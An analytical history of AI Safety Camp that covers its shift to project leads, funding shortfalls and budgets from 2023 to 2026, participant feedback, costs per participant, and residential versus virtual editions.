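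The third reason was that the camp no longer had to compete with other programmes for mentors. The organisers would look for thoughtful people who might become well known later, instead of those who already were. The first five editions had not relied on established mentors either, but their teams had often had nobody to guide them. With project leads, each team could have someone in charge without needing a mentor. The organisers also listed savings on venues and flights under this reason, though these came from being online.

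The last reason was flexible hours. People could take part from their own time zone, alongside a degree or a job, and find out whether they wanted a career in AI safety. This flexibility came from remote, part-time work, which AISC5 and AISC6 had already offered, so it cannot explain why the organisers introduced project leads in 2023.

The organisers later allowed leads to combine the format with meeting in person. For AISC10, leads could apply to stay at the EA Hotel in Blackpool for some or all of the edition, and could give preference to team members able to join them there. The organisers warned that leads who gave this preference might lose some good applicants.

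### The argument about mentors in January 2024

The organisers announced in January 2024 that they would not run another edition without funding. Thomas Kwa, who had done AI safety research, replied that there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had a good reason to turn the camp down. Kwa knew from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but thought newer programmes were now better.

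Kwa's main example was MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, in which established researchers mentor people entering the field. It had 63 participants and 20 mentors that winter. Kwa thought MATS had improved steadily over two years and become more prestigious than AI Safety Camp, so the camp would not attract the best people. Kwa also thought the camp might be wasting its mentors' time on weaker participants. Kwa had found only two papers from camp projects since 2022, neither at a leading conference.

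One reply came from the AISC6 participant who had found the leads' projects no worse than those of 2022. This person, who used the name Laplace and had just given the camp €5,000, wrote that the camp was not trying to do what MATS did. As Laplace understood it, the organisers wanted a structure "that works without established mentors", because the shortage of mentors was holding back training across the field. Only the 2022 edition had had many established mentors, and people had praised the earlier editions too. Laplace thought the lead format might let the camp grow far larger than a programme like MATS could.

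Linsefors similarly argued that after MATS had taken the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, dozens of people who could mentor others and hundreds worth mentoring remained. MATS had to make the most of a few people's time, but the camp could accept unknown leads who were glad to put in the hours in return for help with their projects. She agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but thought it was "kind of insane" to believe that MATS never rejected anyone worth accepting, and pointed out that some people had gone on to MATS after the camp. Those people may not have applied to MATS earlier, so this is only weak evidence that it had overlooked them.

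Another commenter noted that MATS asks applicants about their previous research experience, which they have to get somewhere. Kwa later accepted that Linsefors might be right about admitting less talented people, but still had doubts about the research. Kwa thought a post by Gillen's AISC8 team was slightly weaker than Kwa's own related post and had taken more than twice as long. A member of the team replied that they had put in perhaps 12 to 15 weeks of full-time work between them, not 24, and had spent much of that time learning the subject. The member had also found it hard to do research part-time.

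The replies answer the worry about wasting mentors' time fairly well, since the camp no longer used many mentors, but they are less convincing on the quality of the projects. Linsefors said she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent argument for how it would help and no large risk of harm. "Our participants are adults," she wrote, and they could decide whether a project was worth their time. But the camp exists partly because newcomers find it hard to tell which questions are worth working on. A written plan makes this easier, but it doesn't give them the experience to judge whether the plan is good. One person from the previous edition had told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

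Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund had been more critical of the leads. In a comment that another user copied into the discussion, he said he had considered the camp for a grant, as far as he remembered for the 2023 edition. He was unexcited by almost all the leads and their research directions, and thought the leads were markedly worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but he liked so few that he recommended against a grant.

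Laplace's better opinion of the projects was based on only a brief look at those for 2024. Habryka had evaluated the leads and teams directly, so his opinion probably deserves more weight, at least for AISC8. He also said the format had made him pay more attention to the individual projects. Before each of the first five editions, a funder had no projects to examine and had to judge the camp mainly by its past results. Once leads proposed the projects, a funder could read the proposals first and decide against them.

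## 2024 to 2026: the project-lead format with few staff and little money

In June 2023, as AISC8 was ending, the organisers froze a year's salary for three staff because the money had come from FTX. The operations coordinator had to leave. AI Safety Camp told donors that December that the other two organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, had decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

The organisers still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for stipends. In its September 2023 call for leads, AI Safety Camp offered $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member who wanted it, and warned that it could not reimburse software subscriptions or cloud computing. The organisers had set these amounts for about 60 participants, but more than twice as many joined. According to AI Safety Camp's statistics document, they paid out $93,600. At the planned rates, that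 would cover all 24 leads but fewer than half of the 122 team members. The only other cost the organisers could recall was $160 for Gatheround, an online meeting service.

### Running AISC9 with two people

AISC9 had 159 participants by Linsefors's count, more than any earlier edition. The only earlier edition with as few organisers was AISC7, which had 12 participants.

Linsefors and Ellen could run the camp with few staff and little money because the project leads did most of the work that grows with the number of participants, including recruiting teams and keeping projects going. The organisers advertised the proposals together, gave leads a recruitment procedure, and arranged the opening weekend and final presentations. They did not follow recruitment closely. Their statistics list only 40 interviews for AISC9, with a note that some or many leads had not kept that field up to date.

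Forty people applied to lead a project, and Ellen and Linsefors could not delegate the individual advice on proposals, which was their biggest bottleneck. Either of them could accept a project without the other's agreement. Only four of the 29 projects they advertised were in Ellen's area, restricting AI development, so Linsefors must have handled most of the proposals. After the edition ended, she used AI Safety Camp's announcement of AISC10 to ask for volunteers who could comment on particular areas of research.

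In a comment on AI Safety Camp's appeal for AISC11, Ellen wrote that organisers spent more than half their time on general communications and logistics. Feedback, which took less of their time, was probably the bottleneck because it needed someone who understood the field and because nearly all of it had to happen in about four weeks each autumn.

The statistics also list five AISC9 projects as cancelled and two as split, which would account for the fall from 29 projects to 26. In the discussion under AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal, Linsefors said that with enough staff, the organisers could have helped leads make better projects. The staff shortage may not have caused the cancellations, however.

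### What $58,000 or $313,000 would buy

In December 2023 the organisers published two example budgets for the next edition. Both assumed a salary of $7,000 per organiser per month. The last column shows what they later reported spending on AISC10:

| | Minimal edition | Normal edition | AISC10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Two, for four months | Three, for six months | Three |
| Salaries | $56,000 | $126,000 | $110,000 |
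| Software | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Refunds of teams' expenses | None | None | $2,000 |
| Stipends | None | $185,000 | $76,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 | $189,000 |

In the minimal edition, the organisers would do only what was needed to get the programme started. They would not support teams during the projects or have time to evaluate the edition or improve the next one. The normal edition would add a third organiser, pay each organiser for more hours, and pay stipends to an estimated 40 leads and 125 team members.

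By late January 2024 the organisers were considering an even smaller edition. They had offers of $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, but would receive the money only if offers reached $28,000. With that amount, they thought they might get the project leads started over two and a half months and "leave the rest to them". This was realistic only because each team now had a lead. In 2018, several of the Prague teams had lost momentum without one.

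Donors on Manifund eventually gave $65,500, enough for the minimal edition. Later in 2024 the organisers announced they had found money for AISC10 and for their unpaid salaries. They did not say where it came from. It may have included some of the frozen FTX money, but this is a guess. They also had enough left to try out a third organiser to help with the growing number of proposals, and to pay some stipends to participants in low-income countries.

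AISC10 therefore had nearly the staff of a normal edition but less than half of the stipends.

### AISC10 as an example of scale

For AISC10, which ran from January to April 2025, 51 people applied to lead a project and the organisers admitted 31. At least nine of these leads had been to the camp before. The third organiser was Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher who already mentored junior researchers informally. If everyone submitted one proposal, each of the three organisers had an average of 17 to comment on, compared with 20 the year before.

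The number of people applying to join a team rose much faster, from 240 to 418. The leads interviewed 258 of them and invited 173, of whom 156 joined. On average, each lead received 13 or 14 applications, held eight interviews and ended up with five team members. At half an hour each, the interviews would take each lead about four hours. Doing all of them would have taken the organisers about 129 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. For AISC6, when the organisers still selected participants, there were only 81 interviews.

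The extra applicants made the camp more selective but not much bigger. About half of the applicants to AISC9 teams joined one, compared with 37 per cent for AISC10. Leads could have taken more people, but each additional member would have added to their work, and the organisers' template suggested teams of three to five.

Some project leads ran much larger teams. In its list of AISC10 outputs, AI Safety Camp (2025) named 23 people on a project about how AI models predict sequences of numbers, compared with three on Johannes Mayer's project about learning patterns in simple computable worlds. The larger team reported only preliminary results and planned to continue.

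Leads also used the format in different ways. Every week, Abram Demski gave a talk on one research agenda and met individually with each of four team members, which was closer to mentoring than to what Linsefors expected of leads. Two of the members became co-authors of a paper. Members of another team mostly did individual research and met once a week to discuss it. Although the edition was online, a third team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

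Former participants also began to lead projects. Judging by the names in the two project lists, at least six AISC10 team members led or co-led projects in AISC11. Manuela García Toro, for instance, worked on expanding the campaign group PauseAI in 2025 and led a project on the psychological risks of chatbots in 2026. Preeti Ravindra and Evan Harris were on a team led by Nell Watson and then led one together. Since taking part once is enough to qualify as a lead, a larger edition can provide more leads for the next one, but it does not provide more people to comment on their proposals.

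### Deciding the size of AISC11 by its budget

In January 2025, with AISC10 just starting, the organisers were raising money again. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, told donors what each amount would pay for:

| Amount raised | Projects | What the organisers would do |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | Support projects without running a full edition |
| $40,000 | 25 | Run AISC11 with two organisers |
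| $70,000 | 35 | Add a third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 | Also pay stipends |

The organisers expected to have $21,000 left from earlier editions. With another $40,000, Ellen and Kralisch would earn $30,500 each, so the edition would cost about as much as the minimal edition in the 2023 budget. With another $15,000, they would earn $18,000 each and might hold an informal event for past participants instead.

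According to this plan, organisers' time limited the number of projects much more than stipends did. An extra $30,000 for a third organiser would allow ten more projects, while a further $230,000 for stipends would allow five more. Ellen described stipends as a way to get people to commit to a project and to let young researchers concentrate on it without a side job. The organisers did not claim that stipends were a cheap way to expand.

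Linsefors was more doubtful about stipends. In the discussion under Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025), someone asked whether they accounted for most of the cost and little of the benefit. She calculated that stipends made up 76 per cent of the full budget and agreed that they probably provided not much more than 20 per cent of the value. She called them the least cost-effective part of the camp, except for participants in low-income countries, where a small payment buys more.

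Stipends mattered to some leads. Chris Leong, who led an AISC10 project on using AI to give wise advice, wrote in a comment on the Manifund appeal that the stipend had reduced money worries and made it easier to concentrate on the project. Leong also credited the weekly meetings, which cost the organisers almost nothing, with getting work done that would otherwise have been put off until the next day.

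Linsefors had decided to stop organising and stay on as an adviser. Austin Chen of Manifund wondered whether the camp was in a vicious cycle, with organisers leaving for lack of money and donors holding back for lack of organisers. Linsefors answered that she was mainly tired of organising and wanted to do other things. She said that she usually lost interest after running the same event a couple of times, and that nothing was wrong with the camp. She did not give money as a reason, though in 2023 she and Ellen had described themselves as a little worn out from running operations, which more money would have let them hire someone to do.

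Ellen told Chen that the camp had always alternated between years with little money and sudden large grants, and that stable funding would let the organisers plan better editions. Ellen thought the weakest editions were AISC3, when Ellen was burned out, and AISC4, when COVID-19 forced the organisers to move online quickly. Ellen remembered both as having very little money, but AISC4 ended with most of its money unspent, so its problems had more to do with the sudden change of plan.

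Donors gave $45,115 for AISC11, enough for two organisers and 25 projects but not for a third organiser. The edition's homepage lists 27 projects, close to the number planned. In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch had commented on 31 proposals and accepted 19, while Ellen had ten projects. The total of 29 is two more than the homepage lists, so two leads may have withdrawn or kept their projects off the public list.

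### Changes to the format by AISC11

The basic arrangement stayed the same, but the organisers changed several rules. AI Safety Camp was still recruiting "research leads" in its August 2024 call for AISC10, but a year later it asked for "project leads". The organisers didn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is that the old title did not suit people who would be organising protests or making videos. The two titles had also become separate roles in one AISC10 project, where Ellen was project lead and Anders Sandberg was research lead.

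The organisers had halved the weekly minimum to five hours for AISC9, when they were most short-staffed, but did not connect the two. Going back to 10 hours required no extra resources and may have discouraged people who were only mildly interested.

They also limited applicants to two proposals each, having previously allowed any number. This would have reduced the feedback they had to give, but leads had less time to use it. The gap between the application deadline and the deadline for revised proposals fell from four weeks for AISC9 and AISC10 to three for AISC11. With 31 proposals, Kralisch would have had to handle about ten a week, unless many arrived early. The organisers then scheduled nearly two weeks before publishing the accepted projects, compared with five days for AISC10.

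The work became more clearly divided between two coordinators. Ellen continued to coordinate projects to stop or pause AI development, and Kralisch took over conceptual and technical research from Linsefors. In 2023 the organisers had hoped to expand from four stop/pause projects to 15 if they got the money. They had about five each in AISC9 and AISC10, and ten in AISC11. Stop/pause projects rose from about a seventh of AISC9 to over a third of the projects accepted for AISC11.

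The organisers cut stipends further. Leads in AISC10 could apply for $1,500 wherever they lived, but when applications for AISC11 opened, there was no money for stipends. Only participants in low-income countries would be eligible for them if a grant came in time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered to match donations, and the organisers set aside its contribution for those stipends, teams' expenses and a $10,000 salary increase.

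### Broad range, divided donors

Accepting many kinds of project made the camp easier to expand but harder to fund. Linsefors said in the Manifund discussion that the organisers accepted every project that met a minimum standard, so projects did not compete with one another. She was not surprised that someone reading the list would find most of them unimpressive, and she expected people to disagree about which ones were good. Anyone who donated to the camp as a whole therefore had to help pay for projects they did not like. Chen gave $1,000 but was reluctant to give much more, partly because of Ellen's stop/pause projects.

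One reader of the EA Forum appeal suggested letting donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. Ellen replied that this would be burdensome to administer for stipends, and that the organisers had tended to avoid it because it could cause internal conflict. Yet in December 2023 the organisers had told donors they could earmark money for anything. By late 2025 they were inviting donations of at least $5,000 for a particular area, and two donors had given a total of $15,000 for stop/pause projects.

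Leong thought the organisers expected too much of newcomers by leaving them to judge which projects were worthwhile, and wanted the organisers to filter projects more. Leong argued that if every project needed a strong case for how it would reduce risk, participants would learn to assess such cases themselves. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required a case that made sense and treated it as one of their main criteria. Her reply only partly answered the criticism, because a case can make sense and still depend on an assumption that few researchers would accept.

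### Plans for AISC12

The organisers have since moved towards Leong's position, though they have not said that the criticism influenced them. In late 2025 they wanted more time to help applicants examine their core assumptions before starting a project. In their appeal for AISC12, they planned a "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions" as part of the application process. They hoped this would improve participants' research judgement as well as giving them practice. They did not say who would do the evaluation or whether they would reject more proposals.

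They were also considering "incubating" projects in areas they thought crucial and neglected, particularly slowing down AI development. This seems to mean helping to start projects as well as choosing among applicants' proposals. Ellen had already been doing this outside the camp's editions. If the organisers did much of it, they would have more influence over what people worked on, as they did in 2022 when they recruited mentors to propose topics.

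Both plans would add to the work on proposals, which had been the bottleneck since AISC9. The organisers asked for up to $126,000 for basic costs, including salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. With up to $180,000, they could plan further ahead, and if they raised the full amount, they would try to hire another organiser. They would probably need that extra person to examine proposals more closely without accepting fewer.

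In late January 2026, with about six weeks to go, AI Safety Camp's Manifund page showed no donations towards a minimum of $20,000. Donors seem to have given about $60,000, apparently by other routes, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had originally offered to match $110,000 and a later version of the appeal listed $50,000 of that as remaining.

Under the usual calendar, applications to lead AISC12 projects would have opened in September 2026, and the list of accepted projects would have appeared around the start of November. As of early December, neither the call for applications nor the project list seems to be public. Final participant numbers for AISC11 don't seem to be public either. The organisers may have postponed AISC12 rather than cancelled it, since the AISC8 teams did not start until March.

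## What the figures say about residential and virtual editions

AI Safety Camp has held four residential editions and seven virtual ones. Participants rated the residential camps higher, while the organisers spent far less running most of the virtual editions. Both differences are hard to interpret because the organisers changed the feedback form the same year they moved online, and their records of running costs mostly leave out their own pay.

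The ratings below are averages from AI Safety Camp's statistics document. The numbers of participants for AISC8 to AISC10 include project leads.

| Edition | Format | Participants | Forms returned | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Would recommend the camp | Would contact someone outside own team for help (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Residential | 20 | 20 | 4.75 | Not available | Not asked |
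| AISC2 | Residential | 27 | 21 | 4.76 | 4.71 out of 5 | Not asked |
| AISC3 | Residential | 28 | 25 | 4.46 | 4.58 out of 5 | Not asked |
| AISC4 | Virtual | 24 | 19 | 3.83 | 8.44 out of 10 | 3.28 |
| AISC5 | Virtual | 22 | 19 | 4.16 | 8.21 out of 10 | 3.00 |
| AISC6 | Virtual | 45 | 19 | 4.16 | 8.68 out of 10 | 2.74 |
| AISC7 | Residential | 12 | No form | – | – | – |
| AISC8 | Virtual | 79 | 34 | 3.88 | 7.56 out of 10 | 2.50 |
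| AISC9 | Virtual | 146 | 44 | 4.05 | 8.30 out of 10 | 2.50 |
| AISC10 | Virtual | 187 | No usable figures | – | – | – |

The document's AISC10 entry repeats AISC9's ratings, costs and final number of team members, so these figures can't be used as results for 2025.

### Satisfaction before and after 2020

All three residential camps with a feedback form scored higher than all five virtual editions with usable results. But the gap between Madrid (AISC3) and the best-rated virtual editions is only 0.30, slightly less than the rise between AISC4 and AISC5, both online. The groups were also small. With 19 forms, one person answering 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.21.

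The change in wording is a bigger problem. Up to Madrid, the organisers asked participants how they felt about the camp, and from AISC4 they asked how satisfied they were. Someone may feel wonderful about a camp after ten days in the countryside with new friends, yet be only fairly satisfied with it. Only residential camps got the older question and only virtual editions got the newer one, so a difference in scores could come from the wording, the place or both. AISC7 could have helped, as a residential camp held two years after the change, but the organisers collected feedback only in conversation.

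In a comment on the AISC11 appeal, Ellen recalled running the poorly organised Madrid edition "across rooms in a Spanish hotel". Participants still gave it a higher score than any virtual edition has received. Living together may have made up for the poor organisation, or people may be more generous when asked about their feelings.

The scores for recommending the camp are also hard to compare, because the organisers switched from a scale of 5 to a scale of 10 in 2020. They doubled Madrid's 4.58 to get 9.16 and recorded a fall of 0.72 at AISC4. Doubling isn't quite right, because it turns the lowest answer on the old scale, 1, into 2. If the new scale also started at 1, Madrid's score converts to about 9.06 and the fall is about 0.6. People also use a longer scale differently, and someone who would give a camp 5 out of 5 may well give it 8 or 9 out of 10.

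Madrid and AISC4 are the closest to a fair comparison. AISC4 kept the ten-day length and the participants' own topics, and it was only slightly smaller. Satisfaction fell by 0.63. However, AISC4 participants had applied for a camp in Toronto with free room and board, and it was instead held over video calls in the first months of a pandemic, by organisers who had just had to change their plans. People in AISC5 had joined an edition planned to be online, and satisfaction regained about half of the drop even though nobody met in person. AISC5 also lasted four months, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

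A few questions stayed the same between Madrid and AISC4. The preparation phase scored 3.85 at Madrid and 3.83 at AISC4, as one might expect, since teams prepared online both times. The score for team formation fell from 4.27 to 3.83, even though teams also formed before the ten days began. Team formation had not moved online, so a fall of this size makes it riskier to blame the move for the drop in satisfaction.

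Participants were also about as happy with the socialising at AISC4 (3.39) as they had been in Madrid (3.31). I would have expected a clear fall.

 People may simply expect less company from an online event, or the social side of Madrid may have been poor.

At least 78 per cent of participants returned the form for each edition up to AISC5 that had one, but only 42 per cent did so for AISC6, 43 per cent for AISC8 and 30 per cent for AISC9. Disappointed people are probably less likely to reply, so the later virtual editions may look better than they were. Missing replies cannot explain the low score for AISC4, because 19 of 24 people replied.

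The participants changed too. The organisers accepted 27 of 31 applicants to the first camp but 49 of 229 to AISC6, and from AISC8 project leads chose their own teams. People who set aside ten days and travel abroad may also be keener from the start than people who join from home. Location doesn't explain every difference, since the score for recommending the camp rose by 0.74 from AISC8 to AISC9, which were both online and had project leads.

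### Contact between teams

In 2018, the founders expected people at a residential camp to talk more to members of other teams and to make lasting contacts. The feedback forms do not show whether the founders were right, because the organisers started asking about contact outside the team only after the camp had moved online.

Across the virtual editions, participants' readiness to ask someone outside their team for help fell from 3.28 to 2.50. Their readiness to ask a member of their own team fell much less, from 4.33 to 4.11. The move online cannot have caused a decline between virtual editions, though it may have lowered the starting point.

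The most likely causes of the lower scores are size and intensity. AISC4 brought 24 people together for ten days, while AISC9 had 146 people working part-time for over three months, mostly with their own teams. The score first fell, to 3.00, when the camp was extended to four months with about the same number of participants, and it fell again when the number of participants doubled. Each score came from 19 forms, so these falls could still be due to chance, although the score never rose.

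People have made lasting contacts in both formats. In comments on the AISC11 appeal, JJ Hepburn described attending the Madrid camp, helping organise AISC4, and then joining Linda Linsefors at AI Safety Support, an organisation for people entering the field. Another participant met their collaborators on an AI risk survey at the Madrid camp and probably would not have done the survey otherwise. Karl von Wendt, who took part in 2022 and led a project in 2023, met Daniel Kokotajlo through the online camp and credited Kokotajlo with changing his view of AI. Chris Leong valued the discussions with other participants in 2020, when the camp had just gone online. These people were supporting a fundraiser, so they are not a fair sample, but their comments show that people found collaborators even at a badly organised camp or after a hurried move online.

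### What the organisers spent

The next table separates running costs from stipends, as far as the records allow. The figures for AISC10 come from AI Safety Camp's later report to donors, and the running costs for that edition are software and reimbursements of teams' expenses.

| Edition | Format | Running costs | Stipends | Running costs per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Residential | €11,572 | Not listed | €579 |
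| AISC2 | Residential | €14,762 | Not listed | €547 |
| AISC3 | Residential | About €20,986 | Not listed | €750 |
| AISC4 | Virtual | $11,162 | Not listed | $465 |
| AISC5 | Virtual | $10,191 | Not listed | $463 |
| AISC6 | Virtual | $3,013 | Not listed | $67 |
| AISC7 | Residential | About $24,320 | None paid | About $2,000 |
| AISC8 | Virtual | $683 | $30,750 | $9 |
| AISC9 | Virtual | $160 | $93,600 | $1 |
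| AISC10 | Virtual | $3,000 | $76,000 | $16 |

The first three camps cost roughly $630 to $840 per participant at the exchange rates of the time. AISC7 cost about three times as much per person as the 2018 camp at the same venue, mainly because it had 12 people instead of 27. Its total cost was only about 40 per cent higher. A residential camp of 25 or 30 people would therefore probably cost less than $2,000 per person, though prices have risen since 2018.

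After the camp moved online, AISC4 and AISC5 still cost over $10,000 each. AISC6 cost less than a third of that, with twice as many people. The organisers recorded a single total for each of the first five editions and did not label the figure as operating costs until AISC6, so the totals for AISC4 and AISC5 may include stipends or other payments to people.

By AISC8 and AISC9, the organisers were spending almost nothing on running the programme itself. Participants used Slack, Google Docs and Zoom, and worked from wherever they lived. The organisers listed AISC9's $160 of expenses from memory, so they may have missed something small.

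The document nevertheless gives AISC9 a cost of $770 per participant, slightly above Madrid's €750 before currency conversion. Stipends made up 99.8 per cent of the recorded spending. The organisers seem to have rounded the total up to $94,000 and divided it by the 122 team members, leaving out the 24 leads, who could also receive stipends. Including the leads lowers the figure to about $642. The $383 per participant recorded for AISC8 is also mostly stipends, though dividing by the 79 participants in the table gives about $398.

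The organisers have to pay for a venue to hold a residential camp, but they can cut stipends and still run a virtual edition, as they did for AISC11. Comparing AISC9's $770 with the cost of the Madrid camp therefore leaves out most of the saving from going online.

Comparing only the running costs has the opposite problem, because they leave out the organisers' work. Linsefors and Ellen ran AISC9 as volunteers, and its recorded costs exclude the back pay they later found money for. The $683 for AISC8 is far too little to include salaries for three organisers over several months. The planned budget for Madrid excludes organisers' pay, according to a note next to it. The document does not show whether the costs of every early edition leave out organisers' pay, but the founders of the first camp were volunteers.

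Paying the organisers raises the cost per participant considerably. The $56,000 for salaries in their minimal budget of December 2023 would have come to about $384 for each AISC9 participant. AISC10 did pay its organisers and cost $189,000 in total, or about $1,011 per participant. Of that, $588 was organisers' pay, $406 was stipends and only $16 was running costs.

AISC10 cost more per person than any of the first three camps, even though it had no venue. This does not show that online editions are inherently more expensive, because volunteers ran the early camps and nobody recorded what their time was worth. Paid organisers would probably cost more per person at a residential camp, which has fewer participants.

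### Arb Research's assessment

The organisers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy with ties to the camp, $10,000 for an outside evaluation. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb published *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* on 23 January 2024. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both been participants, and the organisers count Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers had a chance to comment before publication.

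Holton and Yagudin wanted to know how many people had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. They sent a survey to participants from every edition and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4 to AISC6 to find those who had published on AI since the camp but not before it. They did not count papers from the camp project or from later work on it.

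They found 21 such people. They then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. The true share may be slightly higher, because the organisers recorded only 91 participants in those three editions, so the 101 may include some people who were accepted but never took part.

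All three editions were online. Holton and Yagudin chose them partly because using one format removed differences in location and organisation, and partly because enough time had passed to see what participants did next. This choice left them without an equivalent figure for the residential camps, so their assessment does not show whether meeting in person works better.

The survey cannot be used to compare residential and virtual editions, because Holton and Yagudin did not report its results by format. If people from each edition were equally likely to reply, only about eight of the 24 respondents would have attended a residential camp. The typical respondent had been in touch with five people from the camp afterwards and would feel comfortable contacting five, but these figures combine both formats.

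The search could have been extended to the early camps, but the results would have been hard to interpret because Holton thought those participants were probably unusual in where they lived as well as in their interest in AI safety. The main estimates came only from virtual editions, and a reply under the assessment acknowledged that they probably did not apply more widely.

The former participant's guess that encouragement works 20 times better in person was not based on any measurement, and it concerned only one benefit of the camp. In the same discussion, Linsefors said that a part-time online programme could include people with jobs, and that some established academics and software engineers had joined. Comparing only how much each participant gained would leave out this advantage, because some of these people could not have come to a residential camp.

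Linsefors also mentioned a second report, for which Arb would ask people who had attended several programmes how much each had mattered. The EA Forum's list of posts about the camp, which runs to January 2025, includes only the first report.

### Whether to meet in person again

In December 2023 the organisers said any return to residential camps would depend on money and on Arb's evaluation. Neither condition was really met, since the evaluation did not compare the formats and fundraising for AISC10 was so slow that the organisers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks to avoid cancelling it.

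Uncertain funding makes a residential camp particularly risky because organisers have to commit to a venue months in advance. They can adjust a virtual edition to the amount they raise. Both example budgets in the December 2023 appeal were for virtual editions.

Lack of money is still not a complete explanation. The $76,000 that the organisers spent on stipends for AISC10 would have paid for about 38 places at a camp that cost as much per person as AISC7. They may not have been free to spend it that way, since some donors give money only for stipends. If they were, they had to choose between a residential camp for about 38 people and stipends for some of the 187 who took part online.

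A year later, they no longer offered donors a residential camp as an option. The closest option in the AISC11 appeal was the possible informal event for past participants, and Ellen did not say whether it would be in person.

In its appeal for AISC12, AI Safety Camp presented "our remote program" as a good way to bring in people from places such as India and from fields such as law and hardware design. The organisers did not mention a venue in their spending plans, and they do not seem to have announced that they were giving up residential camps.
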